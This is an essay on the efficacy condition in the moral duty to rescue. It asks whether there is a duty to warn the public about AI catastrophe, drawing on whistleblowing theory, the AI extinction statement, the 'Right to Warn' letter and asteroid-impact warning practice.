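# The efficacy condition on rescue duties and warnings the public cannot act on

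## What is a duty to rescue, and why must the act help?

A rescue duty is a moral requirement to prevent a serious harm to someone else when one can do so with only a modest sacrifice. *Rescuing the duty to rescue* (Rulli and Millum, 2014) describes the standard form of this duty as general, meaning that people have it because they are moral agents, even if they have no contract, job or family tie to the person in danger. The efficacy condition limits the duty to acts that are likely to prevent or reduce the harm. This condition matters to debates about artificial intelligence because some prominent researchers and executives warn the public that AI could cause a catastrophe, and it is hard to see what a member of the public could do in response.

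The usual illustration of the duty to rescue comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. A man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, used the case to illustrate the principle that "if it is in our power to prevent something bad from happening" without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He also gave a weaker version, which requires us to act only when we would sacrifice nothing morally significant. He thought even this version obliged people in rich countries to give far more to the refugees then starving in Bengal.

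T. M. Scanlon proposed a less demanding principle in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under it, a person acts wrongly by refusing to prevent a grave harm, or to help someone in desperate trouble, when doing so would require only a small or moderate sacrifice. Scanlon takes a person's earlier rescues into account, so repeated emergencies do not create an unlimited demand.

Writers on applied ethics often use a more detailed formula. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, Tom Beauchamp reports an influential version with four conditions. First, the other person must face a significant loss of, or damage to, some basic interest. Second, the rescuer's action must be necessary, "singly or collaboratively", to prevent it. Third, the action must be likely to prevent it, again singly or collaboratively, so an act can qualify even if it works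 only alongside other people's. Fourth, the action must not bring significant risks, costs or burdens to the rescuer, and the expected benefit to the person in danger must outweigh any burden the rescuer is likely to bear.

Philosophers argue most about the cost condition. Rulli and Millum think that the common limit is too low, and they give the case of a man who could save a child on a railway line by pushing his expensive sports car into the path of the train. Many people think he must. A few philosophers instead reject the general duty altogether. Bernard Gert held that morality forbids causing harm and merely encourages helping, so that only people in particular roles, such as doctors, have duties to help. On his view, private citizens have no duty of rescue that could require them to warn the public. Most moral philosophers disagree with him, according to the same entry, and the rest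 of this discussion assumes that the general duty exists.

### Efficacy and necessity

The necessity condition requires that the harm would not be prevented without the act. It is easy to confuse with efficacy, but either can hold without the other.

Suppose a swimmer is drowning far from shore, and the only person on the beach has a rope that reaches a small part of the way. It would help only if a freak wave threw the swimmer towards her. No one else is coming, so her throw is his one chance and meets the necessity condition. It does not meet the efficacy condition, because it will almost certainly fail. Now suppose the swimmer is close to shore and already holding a rope from a second person on the beach. The first woman's rope would pull him out just as well, so her throw meets the efficacy condition but not the necessity condition.

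For Singer, whether a person's help is necessary depends on what others will do, not on what they could do. He thought it absurd that he would be less obliged to save the drowning child because other people at the pond were doing nothing. Similarly, if everyone gave £5 to the Bengal fund there would be enough, but since most people will give nothing, a donor cannot stop at £5. If others do give, later donors owe no more than the sum still missing. *Reason for Rescue*, a dissertation, defends a narrower view, on which the duty to rescue belongs especially to someone who is the only person in a position to help. That view would release nearly everyone from a duty to warn about AI, since thousands of people know enough to do it.

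Someone might excuse their silence by saying that people have already heard the warning, which is an objection about necessity, or that people can do nothing about it, which is an objection about efficacy. The second objection would still apply if nobody had heard the warning before.

### Why a useless act falls outside the duty

Singer, Scanlon and Beauchamp each give a sufficient condition for a duty to rescue, which is that you can prevent the harm at an acceptable sacrifice. Strictly, none of their principles rules out a duty to do something that will not help. The efficacy condition adds that there is no duty to rescue without a likely benefit, and this claim needs its own defence. Singer came close to it when he remarked that his argument "would have no application" in a world with no bad events that people could prevent at an acceptable sacrifice. But where his principle does not apply,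 another principle might still create a duty.

The main defence of the efficacy condition is that a duty to rescue exists for the sake of the person in danger. A child drowning in a pond needs to get out of the water, and a bystander's effort matters because it can bring that about. A man who wades into the wrong pond may make the same effort, but he does the child no good. If he knew it was the wrong pond, nobody would give him credit for the effort.

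A second defence comes out of the cost condition. A rescue duty takes away some of the rescuer's freedom, and what justifies this is that the expected benefit to the other person exceeds the burden. When the chance of success is zero, the expected benefit is zero too, and a pair of wet shoes outweighs it. (This leaves acts that cost nothing whatever, where the first defence has to do all the work.)

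Violetta Igneski's dissertation, *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001), distinguishes a perfect duty to rescue, which demands a particular act, from an imperfect duty to help the needy, which leaves people some choice about how and when to help. Someone with an imperfect duty who finds that one kind of help is useless can turn to another. A duty to rescue is less flexible because it requires the act that would save this person now, and if no act would, there is nothing for it to require.

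The duty to rescue requires an act only if the act is likely to help. A decent person might try anyway, and someone who sits with a dying stranger does a good thing without rescuing anybody. But any obligation to stay with the stranger is different from the duty to go into a pond to save someone from drowning. Whether an act meets the efficacy condition depends on its chance of helping at the time, so a person who throws a good rope and misses has still done what the duty required. How likely the act must be to help is a separate and harder question.

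### Warnings as rescues

A rescue can consist only of a warning, as in one of the best-known examples in English-speaking law. In *Yuen Kun Yeu v Attorney General of Hong Kong*, the British judge Lord Keith said that a man who sees another about to walk off a cliff has no legal duty to shout. *The Case for Cliff-Top Duties* (Brighton 2011) explains that courts keep moral duties apart from legal ones, so an expert swimmer may lawfully watch a man drown even though the swimmer may have a moral duty to help. Lord Keith's remark is therefore no evidence against a moral duty to shout, and the cliff example easily meets all four of Beauchamp's conditions. The walker faces death, nobody else is going to call out, a shout is likely to stop him, and shouting takes almost no effort.

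A shout works differently from a rope, though. The person on the path only tells the walker about the cliff, and the walker saves himself by stopping. Stopping is a protective action, something a warned person can do to lower their own chance of being harmed. Other examples are leaving a flood plain and refusing a product.

Courts have treated warnings of this kind as rescues. Weinrib's *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* (1980) lists among the American rescue cases a pedestrian who stood in the road to alert drivers to a hazard and a person who stood on railway tracks because a car was stuck on them. The UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) concerned a warning that stopped. In March 2014 Martin Kendall slid off the A413 on black ice, climbed out of his car and waved at passing traffic to slow it down. The police arrived and put out a single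 "slow" sign, and Kendall left in an ambulance. The police then took the sign away and drove off. Within half an hour another driver lost control on the same ice, and he and an oncoming motorist, Malcolm Tindall, died. Working from agreed or alleged facts, the judges called the officers' failure a serious dereliction of their duty to society at large, but said it did not follow that the police had breached a legal duty of care to particular drivers.

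Kendall's waving was useful because a driver who understood it could brake. Medical ethics has a similar requirement. Rulli and Millum treat the clinician's duty to warn as a duty to rescue, and fulfilling it can be risky, since an American doctor who breaks a patient's confidence may face civil or criminal liability. They write that clinicians must tell relatives or other people about a patient's infection or genetic risk only "when an actionable intervention against the threat exists". If nothing can be done about the disease, the doctor keeps the secret. This is very close to the argument about AI.

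### The argument applied to AI

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems cause or enable death or harm on a vast scale, up to human extinction. The best-known warning of one is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023 with a long list of signatures. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

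The signatures on the AI extinction statement are a fair guide to who might owe the public a warning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Company staff such as Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI also signed, as did scientists with no product to sell, such as the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders did not sign. No government signed, though a former president of Estonia, Kersti Kaljulaid, did, and governments can issue their own warnings.

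These warners are not all in the same position as the man on the cliff path. Weinrib discusses an old English case about someone who dug a hole in a highway and failed to light it at night. The court refused to treat the missing light as a mere failure to help, because the defendant had made the hole. A company that builds a dangerous AI system is more like the digger than a passer-by, and may owe a warning for reasons unrelated to rescue. Scientists are closer to the passer-by, although Rulli and Millum argue that professionals have heavier rescue duties within their own field than other people do. On their account, governments have rescue duties first to their own populations.

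The signatories' statement offered ordinary readers no advice to follow, such as "stop" or "slow down". Its preamble said the aim was to "open up discussion" of the most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", according to Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

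This is where the inefficacy argument gets its grip. It has four steps:

1. A rescue duty binds a person only if the act is likely to help.
2. A warning helps only by letting the people who hear it protect themselves.
3. Individuals cannot protect themselves from an AI catastrophe.
4. So nobody has a rescue duty to warn them of one.

Steps 1 to 3 are tested in turn in the sections that follow. Anyone who accepts all three has to accept the conclusion in step 4. But that conclusion leaves open that warning people is good, and that somebody owes a warning on other grounds, as the company that dug the hole might.

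The argument depends on step 2 more than its plain wording suggests. On the cliff path, the only immediate help a warning can give is direct help, meaning harm reduced because the people warned protect themselves. Indirect help is harm reduced because a warning leads others, such as lawmakers, companies or researchers, to reduce the hazard. Someone who shouts about the cliff might also, in time, get the council to build a fence, which would help walkers who never heard the shout. Hendrycks plainly wanted indirect help. In the Center's press release he called on the AI industry and governments to confront the risk, and spoke of putting guardrails in place and setting up institutions. This is evidence of what he hoped the statement would achieve, but not that it succeeded.

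## How likely must it be that the act will help?

The inefficacy argument starts from the claim that a person has a duty to rescue only if the act is likely to help. "Likely" can mean several things, and the argument is more convincing on some readings than on others.

Suppose a woman who owns a small motorboat sees a swimmer in trouble off the beach. Going out would cost her an hour and some fuel, and would put her in no danger. Nobody else has a boat. The efficacy condition has at least four versions that she might apply:

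- *Success version*: she must go only if the trip would in fact save the swimmer.
- *Belief version*: she must go only if she reasonably believes that the trip would save the swimmer.
- *Threshold version*: she must go only if the chance of success is above a fixed level, such as 50%.
- *Expected-benefit version*: she must go only if the benefit of success, multiplied by its probability, outweighs what the trip costs her.

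Now vary the odds. The swimmer might be close in, with a 90% chance of rescue, or far out, with a 10% chance, or caught in a current that leaves a 0.1% chance. In a fourth case a ferry has sunk, and the same hour in the boat gives a 0.1% chance of fetching a ship that would save all 1,000 passengers. Otherwise they all drown. A 0.1% chance of saving 1,000 people amounts to one expected life. Whether she has a duty to try depends on the version:

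| Chance of success | Expected lives saved | Belief version | Threshold version (50%) | Expected-benefit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, one swimmer | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10%, one swimmer | 0.1 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.1%, one swimmer | 0.001 | No | No | Doubtful |
| 0.1%, 1,000 passengers | 1 | No | No | Yes |

The table leaves out the success version because a rescuer can't apply it when deciding whether to go. On this version, if the swimmer with a 90% chance sinks before she arrives, she had no duty to go. If she stays at home in the 0.1% case, and a lucky current would have carried the swimmer to her boat, she has done wrong. A defender can consistently say that she did wrong but deserves no blame, since she could not have known. That still doesn't help her decide whether to go. When the outcome depends on chance, there may not even be a fact about what would have happened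 if she had gone.

The same difficulty arises in self-defence, where a person under attack should use the least harmful means available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of a victim who could have escaped through a hidden trapdoor but had no evidence that it existed. The trapdoor does not make his use of force unnecessary, because necessity depends on what he had reason to believe.

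The belief version handles the trapdoor case, but it is too lenient toward the boat owner. If the trip has a 10% chance of saving the swimmer, she does not believe that it will work, because it will probably fail. Few people would accept that excuse from someone who let a swimmer drown to save herself an hour. The version could instead require only a reasonable belief that the trip *might* work, but then almost any chance would be enough, even 0.1%. Requiring reasonable belief settles whose information matters and stops the owner from excusing herself by refusing to look at the sea, but it does not settle how high the chance of success must be.

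### Thresholds and expected benefits

A threshold answers that question clearly, but the answer depends on whether one judges the trips separately or together. Suppose ten swimmers get into trouble over a summer, each with a 10% chance of rescue. If a 50% threshold applies to each trip, the owner never has to go out. But if she went every time, she would spend ten hours in total and have about a 65% chance of saving at least one person, so the trips taken together would meet the threshold.

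The ferry case raises a similar problem. The trip has a 0.1% chance of saving all 1,000 passengers together, so it fails the threshold. If each passenger instead had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance of saving at least one would be about 63% and the trip would pass, although the expected number of lives saved is one in both cases. The same problem arises if the threshold is lowered to 5%, so anyone who wants a threshold has to say what counts as success and over what period.

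Thresholds protect people from an endless series of demands that each have only a tiny chance of doing good, which may be why they are still used in practice. The four-part formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on beneficence combines two of the versions, requiring both likely success and an expected benefit greater than the burden. The ferry trip easily meets the expected-benefit requirement but fails the likelihood requirement if "likely" means anything like "more likely than not".

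The expected-benefit version seems right about the 10% case, since a tenth of a life is worth far more than an hour. The case of the lone swimmer with a 0.1% chance is harder. At those odds, saving one person would take a thousand one-hour trips on average, or about six months of full-time work. Singer would probably think a life is worth that much time. Someone who, like Scanlon, requires only small or moderate sacrifices might disagree. But the owner on the beach has to give up only one hour, and most people would think better of her if she went.

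The ferry case raises an objection to counting expected lives. Each of the 1,000 passengers gets the same 0.1% chance as the lone swimmer. If his claim on an hour of her time is weak, it is not obvious why a thousand equally weak claims should add up to a strong one. Scanlon's followers can press this point because his theory compares individuals' objections one at a time instead of adding them together. But people do add small chances together when they build a flood wall, which lowers each resident's risk only slightly and is worth building because it protects many residents.

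The other objection is that the expected-benefit version sets no minimum probability of success. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion people has an expected value of eight lives, so anyone could make a trivial gesture obligatory by describing a large enough disaster. Decision theorists call this problem fanaticism, and it matters for AI because the warnings are about everyone dying.

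A partial answer is to combine the expected-benefit version with the belief version, so that only a probability based on evidence counts. The boat owner could base her 0.1% estimate on tide tables and records of past rescues. A number someone made up to win an argument would not oblige her to act. The problem remains where good evidence supports a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, but such cases are rare.

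With this change, step 1 of the inefficacy argument is plausible but weaker than it seems. It requires only that an act's chance of helping be high enough, given how much is at stake and how small a burden the act imposes on the rescuer. To show that nobody has a rescue duty to warn the public of AI catastrophe, one must therefore show that a warning has almost no chance of helping, not just that it will probably fail.

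### The success condition in self-defence

Philosophers debate a similar condition on self-defence, called the success condition. It holds that people may harm an attacker in self-defence only if the harm has a reasonable chance of averting the threat. In one case from the Stanford entry on self-defence, a poisoner has already given her victim a lethal dose with no antidote. Harming the poisoner cannot save him, so on many views he has no right of self-defence against her, even though she is guilty.

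Daniel Statman argued that this condition has a shocking result. If self-defence requires a reasonable chance of success, the Jews who rose against the Germans in the Warsaw ghetto in April 1943 had no right to kill their attackers in self-defence, because they knew they were almost certain to die. Statman's solution is that they were defending their honour, which they necessarily saved by resisting, even though they could not save their lives. *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth, 2022) sets out this solution and rejects it.

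Hereth's objection is a dilemma. If the victims would have kept their honour without fighting, violence was not necessary to protect it, so the act fails the separate requirement that defensive harm be necessary. If they would have lost it, then victims who do not resist, including victims of rape, are dishonoured, which Hereth finds atrocious. Bowen, in *Necessity and Liability*, adds that a person who wants to affirm her equal worth would have to show that hurting the attacker is the most effective way to do it.

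Honour might still be a good reason to fight. But if defending honour is enough to meet a success condition, every determined act of resistance succeeds by definition, and the condition excludes nothing. Someone who warns the public could similarly say that their aim was to speak honestly, and that they achieved it as soon as the warning appeared. Honesty may be a good reason to speak, but the aim of a rescue is to keep someone from harm, and the rescuer cannot replace it with an easier one.

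Gerald Lang's *Against the Odds* raises the different worry that a success condition makes it less acceptable to resist a bully the bigger the bully is. Requiring a minimum chance of success for rescue has a similar defect. Large hazards are often harder to prevent than small ones, so a fixed threshold would release people from the duty to try when the most lives are at stake. The expected-benefit version largely avoids this, because higher stakes can make up for lower odds.

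Writers on self-defence also weigh the probability of success against harm, without setting a minimum probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-defence, a victim can kill his attacker, with a 0.9 chance of surviving, or break the attacker's arm, with a 0.1 chance. Most people would accept the killing. If breaking the arm had a 0.7 chance of saving him, killing might be wrong. *The Limits of Self-Defense* generalises this, holding that the right option is the one with the morally best trade-off between probability of success and expected harm.

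How likely a defender's success must be may also depend on whom the attempt endangers. Suzanne Uniacke, in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success* (2014), defends the common view that a state needs a reasonable prospect of success before it goes to war, while a person may defend herself even when the odds are poor. She traces the difference to assumptions about political authority. Authority might matter because a government that fights a hopeless war sacrifices other people's lives. Uniacke still sets a minimum for individuals. Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, quotes her as holding that a person must at least believe the force "is capable of fending off" the threat to some extent.

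The success condition limits when a person may hurt someone, whereas the efficacy condition limits when a person must help. A woman who takes her boat out to attempt a hopeless rescue hurts nobody, so she needs no justification for trying. She may therefore go even when the odds are too low to oblige her to.

### Help must outweigh the harm it does

That changes if the trip endangers other people. Suppose the boat has a 10% chance of saving the swimmer, but its wake has a 20% chance of capsizing a dinghy and drowning the child in it. On average, the trip would cause 0.1 more deaths than it prevents. The efficacy condition should therefore be applied to the expected help minus any expected harm from the rescue. Even this test may be too lenient, because many philosophers think that causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. On their view, a 10% chance of saving the swimmer would not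 justify even a 10% chance of drowning the child.

The ethics of defence has the same rule. Lawfare's *Revising, or Rejecting, 'Reasonable Prospect of Success' in Just Wars?* reports the philosopher Helen Frowe's view that self-defence is wrong if it is likely to be futile and exposes bystanders to significant harm.

A warning can also do harm. The pedestrian who stands in the road to alert drivers might cause a crash. A false alarm can frighten people into doing something dangerous or lead them to ignore the next one. A detailed warning may help someone exploit the hazard it describes, a real concern when the warning is about how an AI system could help make a weapon. So showing that a warning might do some good is not enough to show that it meets the efficacy condition.

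### De George's conditions for whistleblowing

Employees who discover that their company's product is dangerous face these questions with far more to lose than an hour. Whistleblowing means disclosing, as a member of an organisation, something harmful or wrong that the organisation is doing. The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known set of conditions for it, and Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, gives them in his own words. In summary they are:

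1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employees have made their concerns known to their superiors.
3. If their immediate superiors do not satisfy them, they have exhausted the channels inside the corporation, including the board of directors.
4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that his view is correct and the company's policy is wrong.
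5. There is strong evidence that making the information public will in fact prevent the threatened harm.

De George offered the first three conditions as a rule of thumb for when engineers and other workers are "morally permitted to go public". He thought the fourth and fifth also had to hold before an engineer had a moral *obligation* to do so. So on his account, the prospect of success affects only whether an employee must speak out, not whether she may.

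Secondary accounts often omit this distinction. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives all five conditions as one set of guidelines for whether whistleblowing is "justified and even morally required". Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle?* (2024) lists them as criteria for when it is permitted. If all five had to be met for permission, an engineer who expected the public to ignore her would do wrong by speaking. The passage that Lee reproduces does not imply this.

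The wording of the fifth condition also varies, and the variants resemble different versions of the efficacy condition. De George sets a high threshold by requiring strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. In the TU Delft version, the employee needs good reason to believe that publicity will "(probably)" do so at reasonable cost. Ethics Sage requires a reasonable belief that going public will bring about the necessary change and is worth the risk to oneself, which adds a weighing of risk to the belief version. An engineer who thought she had a 30% chance of stopping a dangerous project would have no obligation under any of the three.

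That is hard to accept if the project is dangerous enough. Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study* describes a nuclear power plant that is almost certain to suffer a catastrophic meltdown, and holds that an engineer should be willing to risk her job for "a chance of preventing the disaster". This is the reasoning of the expected-benefit version. If the meltdown would kill 1,000 people, a 30% chance of stopping it would save 300 lives in expectation, at the risk of one career. The case study concedes that the demand is unfair to the engineer, since she did not cause the danger, at least not intentionally. But it would be more unfair for the public to suffer because she kept quiet.

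### Davis's objection

De George's theory applies the duty to rescue to the workplace, and Ethics Sage says that duty is the basis of the "standard theory" of whistleblowing. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Michael Davis argues that this theory conflicts with what is known about real whistleblowers, and that it has too many exceptions to dismiss them as oddities.

He describes three paradoxes. The first, the paradox of burden, is that a duty that applies only when the burden is small does not fit whistleblowers, whose employers often demote, bully or fire them, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), and who sometimes go to prison. The second, the paradox of missing harm, is that many whistleblowers expose wrongdoing, such as fraud, that threatens nobody with injury. The third, the paradox of failure, bears directly on efficacy. Whistleblowers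 seldom prevent the harm they reveal, so a theory that justifies whistleblowing by the harm it prevents would justify very little of it.

A standard example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. He argued against the launch the night before it took place in January 1986, but his managers overruled him, and all seven astronauts died. He later told a presidential commission what had happened, but by then his testimony could not help them.

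Tips do help to detect fraud. Ethics Sage reproduces figures for 2022 from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in which tips were the first sign of 42% of the workplace frauds studied, while external auditors were the first to detect only 4%. But the figures cover only detected frauds, so they don't show how many tips led to anything. Most of those frauds had also already cost money by the time anyone reported them.

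Davis instead bases the obligation on complicity. On his theory, an employee must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for a legitimate organisation, belongs to that organisation voluntarily, and believes, correctly and with justification, that it is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks out. These conditions do not require that speaking out prevent anything, or that anyone be at risk of injury. Boisjoly's case fits them better than it fits De George's, because after the disaster his silence would have helped the company to mislead the inquiry.

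Defenders of De George reply that the paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of his view and misreadings of famous cases, including Challenger. His own text gives them a good answer to the paradox of failure. His fifth condition applies only to obligation, so a whistleblower who expects to fail may still go public. The paradox is a serious problem for the Ethics Sage version of the theory, which applies the condition to permission. For De George, it means only that most whistleblowers have done more than they had to. Davis can answer that this is a strange conclusion about an engineer who knows that her company is hiding a lethal defect.

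Under the complicity theory, it is not obvious why an employee must tell the public, since she could often stop contributing to the wrong by resigning quietly. The theory also omits people who know of a danger but had no part in creating it. Suppose an accountant comes across a report that the brakes on the company's cars fail. She has not worked on the brakes, but her silence could kill someone, and De George's account more easily explains why that silence is wrong. Some philosophers extend complicity to cover silence, but the silent accountant then looks much like a bystander who fails to rescue someone.

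An obligation to disclose can rest on at least one other ground. In *Obligatory Whistleblowing*, Boot defends an obligation of remedy for government wrongdoing, which whistleblowing may be the most effective way to fulfil. Other moral reasons can outweigh this obligation, and a person may fulfil it by whistleblowing only under certain conditions, including that they minimise harm.

### Staff at AI companies

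In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to the loss of control over AI systems and human extinction. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it covers illegal acts, and many of these risks were not yet regulated.

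The letter asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asked them to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

This is close to De George's first three conditions. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate internal process, once one exists. They also asked for a *right* to warn, which is a permission, and on De George's account an employee can have that permission without showing that a warning would work. The inefficacy argument concerns duties, so it does not count against the letter.

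Whether staff have a duty to warn is harder to settle and depends a good deal on what they know. A researcher might have documents showing that her company skipped a safety test it had promised to run. She can probably meet the fourth condition, and a board member or regulator who learned of the broken promise could demand the test. Her colleague believes, from general arguments, that advanced AI may kill everyone. He has little documentary evidence that would convince an impartial observer, because experts disagree, and no strong evidence that one more public statement would prevent the catastrophe. De George's conditions would permit both to speak once they had exhausted the internal channels, but could oblige only the researcher, and only if publicity would lead to the test and so prevent serious harm.

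The colleague's duty is more demanding under the expected-benefit version. With billions of lives at stake, even a small chance of making a catastrophe less likely could outweigh his career. But there must be evidence for that chance, and only what he himself adds to it counts, since a thousand people may already have said the same thing.

Under Davis's theory, the colleague's duty to speak out depends on whether his company is doing something seriously wrong and whether his work contributes to it, not on whether he can show that he would make a difference. If he helps to train a model that he justifiably believes is recklessly dangerous, and he is right, he must speak out even if nobody will listen. If he believes instead that his company is careful and that the danger comes from the industry as a whole, he has no obligation under the theory, because he does not think his employer is doing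 wrong. The theory also does not clearly cover someone who left years ago, unless the company is still using his work.

Any duty he has to speak depends on what he would lose by speaking, which depends partly on the law. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, on pain of losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. In theory, legal protection reduces what he would lose, so a smaller chance of helping is enough to create a duty.

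California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public that arises from a catastrophic risk, even if their company has broken no law. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and they do not have to show that the report will do any good. But the Act covers only reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, so it does not protect someone who takes the same information to a newspaper.

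The European Union's whistleblower directive protects some public disclosures. For instance, someone may go public if there is little prospect that the authorities will deal with the breach effectively, so the likely failure of an official report counts in favour of telling the public. The directive covers only breaches of the EU laws it lists, which now include the AI Act. It does not protect an employee who warns that a legal training run could end in catastrophe. In California, he could safely tell the attorney general if assessing such risks is his job, but he may still lose that job if he warns the public.

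## Is a warning pointless if people cannot protect themselves?

Step 2 of the inefficacy argument is that a warning helps only by letting the people who hear it protect themselves. In February 2003 Geoffrey Sommer of the RAND Corporation, which advises the US government, came close to saying the same about asteroids. He told a scientific meeting in Denver that if an extinction-level impact were inevitable, "ignorance for the populace is bliss". According to The Independent's *Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'*, he added that if you can't do anything about a warning, "there is no point in issuing a warning at all".

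Sommer's condition was stricter than that remark suggests. *Preparing for The Big One* (Amos, 2003) quotes him describing a case where "you can't intercept it, you can't move people out of the way". Moving people lets them protect themselves, but if engineers pushed the asteroid off course, the public would be safe without doing anything. His condition therefore doesn't rule out a warning that saves people by prompting someone else to act. Anyone who cites him in support of step 2 has to show that nobody can reduce the danger from AI, which is a much stronger claim than that individuals can't.

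Sommer also thought officials would do better to keep quiet than to issue a useless warning. That claim requires the warning to do some harm, so he pointed to public panic and to policy-makers "scurrying around" to no purpose. If a warning has no chance of helping, even a small social harm makes it worse than silence.

### The cost of false alarms

In his dissertation, Sommer (2004) looked more closely at these costs, especially the cost of false positives, which are asteroids that seem to threaten the Earth until better data rule them out. After a few nights of observation, astronomers know an asteroid's orbit only roughly, so its possible positions on a future date form a long, thin region of space. If the Earth lies inside that region, there is some chance of an impact. Further observations shrink the region, and as long as the Earth stays inside, it fills a larger share of it and the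 estimated probability rises. Usually the region then shrinks until the Earth is outside it, and the probability falls to almost nothing. In the chapter *Dealing with the Impact Hazard*, Morrison, Harris, Sommer and colleagues (2003) called such false positives inevitable and argued that astronomers should consider their effect on society.

Sommer's dissertation added the public's reaction to a model of costs and benefits. He complained that analysts often ignore uncertain costs, which is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that warnings have no costs. He also held that people who issue warnings should not stand to benefit from them. This principle would count against astronomers who need money for telescopes, and against the heads of AI companies who signed the extinction statement, if their warnings helped to sell their products.

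The dissertation's main proposal, however, was to reassure the public by demonstrating that a deflection system works. NASA took a step in that direction in September 2022, when it crashed its DART spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and measurably changed its orbit. People who know that engineers can deflect an asteroid have less reason to panic at a false alarm, so officials have less to gain from keeping a possible threat secret.

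### Answers to Sommer

Lee Clarke, a sociologist of disasters at Rutgers University, spoke at the same meeting and disagreed with Sommer about panic. According to SpaceDaily's *The Human Dimesions Of A Near-Earth Object Impact* (2003), he cited five decades of research that found people rarely lost control during earthquakes, tornadoes and air crashes. He thought officials who withheld information because they expected hysteria could lose the public's trust and cause their own disaster plans to fail.

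The evidence is mixed. A month before the Denver meeting, the astronomer Clark Chapman wrote a paper for the OECD, *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society* (2003). It describes a brief "mass panic" in China in December 1989, which observers blamed on a mistaken television report, and mentions schoolchildren around the world who were frightened by a mistaken prediction about a mile-wide asteroid. Also, people in an earthquake or a burning building can usually do something, such as help a neighbour or find the stairs. Clarke's research is therefore weak evidence of how people would behave if they knew that nothing could save them.

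A better answer is that Sommer's case rarely arises. For an asteroid two or three kilometres across, Chapman thought decades of warning might be enough to deflect it. If deflection failed, governments could still evacuate the worst-hit part of the planet, store food and strengthen communications and medical services. He was pessimistic about a comet, which might appear only months before impact, because such efforts would probably come too late. He wrote that "little can be done" only about objects more than ten kilometres across, and he put the chance of such an impact this century at less than one in a million.

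Sommer said that a problem with "high uncertainty" gave officials an opportunity to "spin" it and avoid global panic. But while the impact is uncertain, officials don't yet know that it is inevitable, and a warning might still lead to better observations or a deflection mission. By the time they are sure that nothing will work, amateur astronomers in several countries will probably have seen the asteroid too.

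A known policy of secrecy would also do harm when no asteroid was coming, since the public could no longer take official silence as good news. Sommer's remarks upset enough people that he stopped giving interviews, according to Dye's *The Time Is Now* (2003). Later that year astronomers found that an asteroid called 2003 QQ47 had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2014. They withdrew the estimate after another day of observations, but it had already produced what The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists track space junk to avert pretty-big-bangs* called "Armageddon-like headlines". Kevin Yates of Britain's Near Earth Object Information Centre defended the announcement, saying that sharing such information should help to dispel the myth that governments and astronomers would hide a dangerous asteroid. The spiked article that quoted him, *Near Earth, but far out* (2003), said the centre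 itself was more likely to encourage the myth.

### Asteroid notices today

Astronomers have since settled the question in favour of openness. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, and a sister body that plans space missions have agreed on these thresholds:

| Response | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a notice | Over 1% | Over 10 m | Any |
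| Start planning a space mission | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |
| Start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |

The threshold for a notice depends on an asteroid's size and its probability of impact, not on whether people in its path could do anything. Preparations such as evacuation plans start only at a 10% probability. The network has also accepted false alarms in advance. If its estimates are accurate, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that just reach the 1% threshold for a notice will miss.

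The asteroid 2024 YR4 tested these rules. A telescope in Chile detected it in December 2024, and astronomers estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across, big enough to devastate a city. In late January 2025 the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%, and the network issued a notice. The places at risk lay along a corridor from the eastern Pacific through northern South America and Africa to South Asia. Almost eight years before the possible impact, astronomers could not tell anyone there whether to leave. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February, the highest it had ever recorded for an asteroid of that size or larger. Within a week the estimate had dropped below 0.01%.

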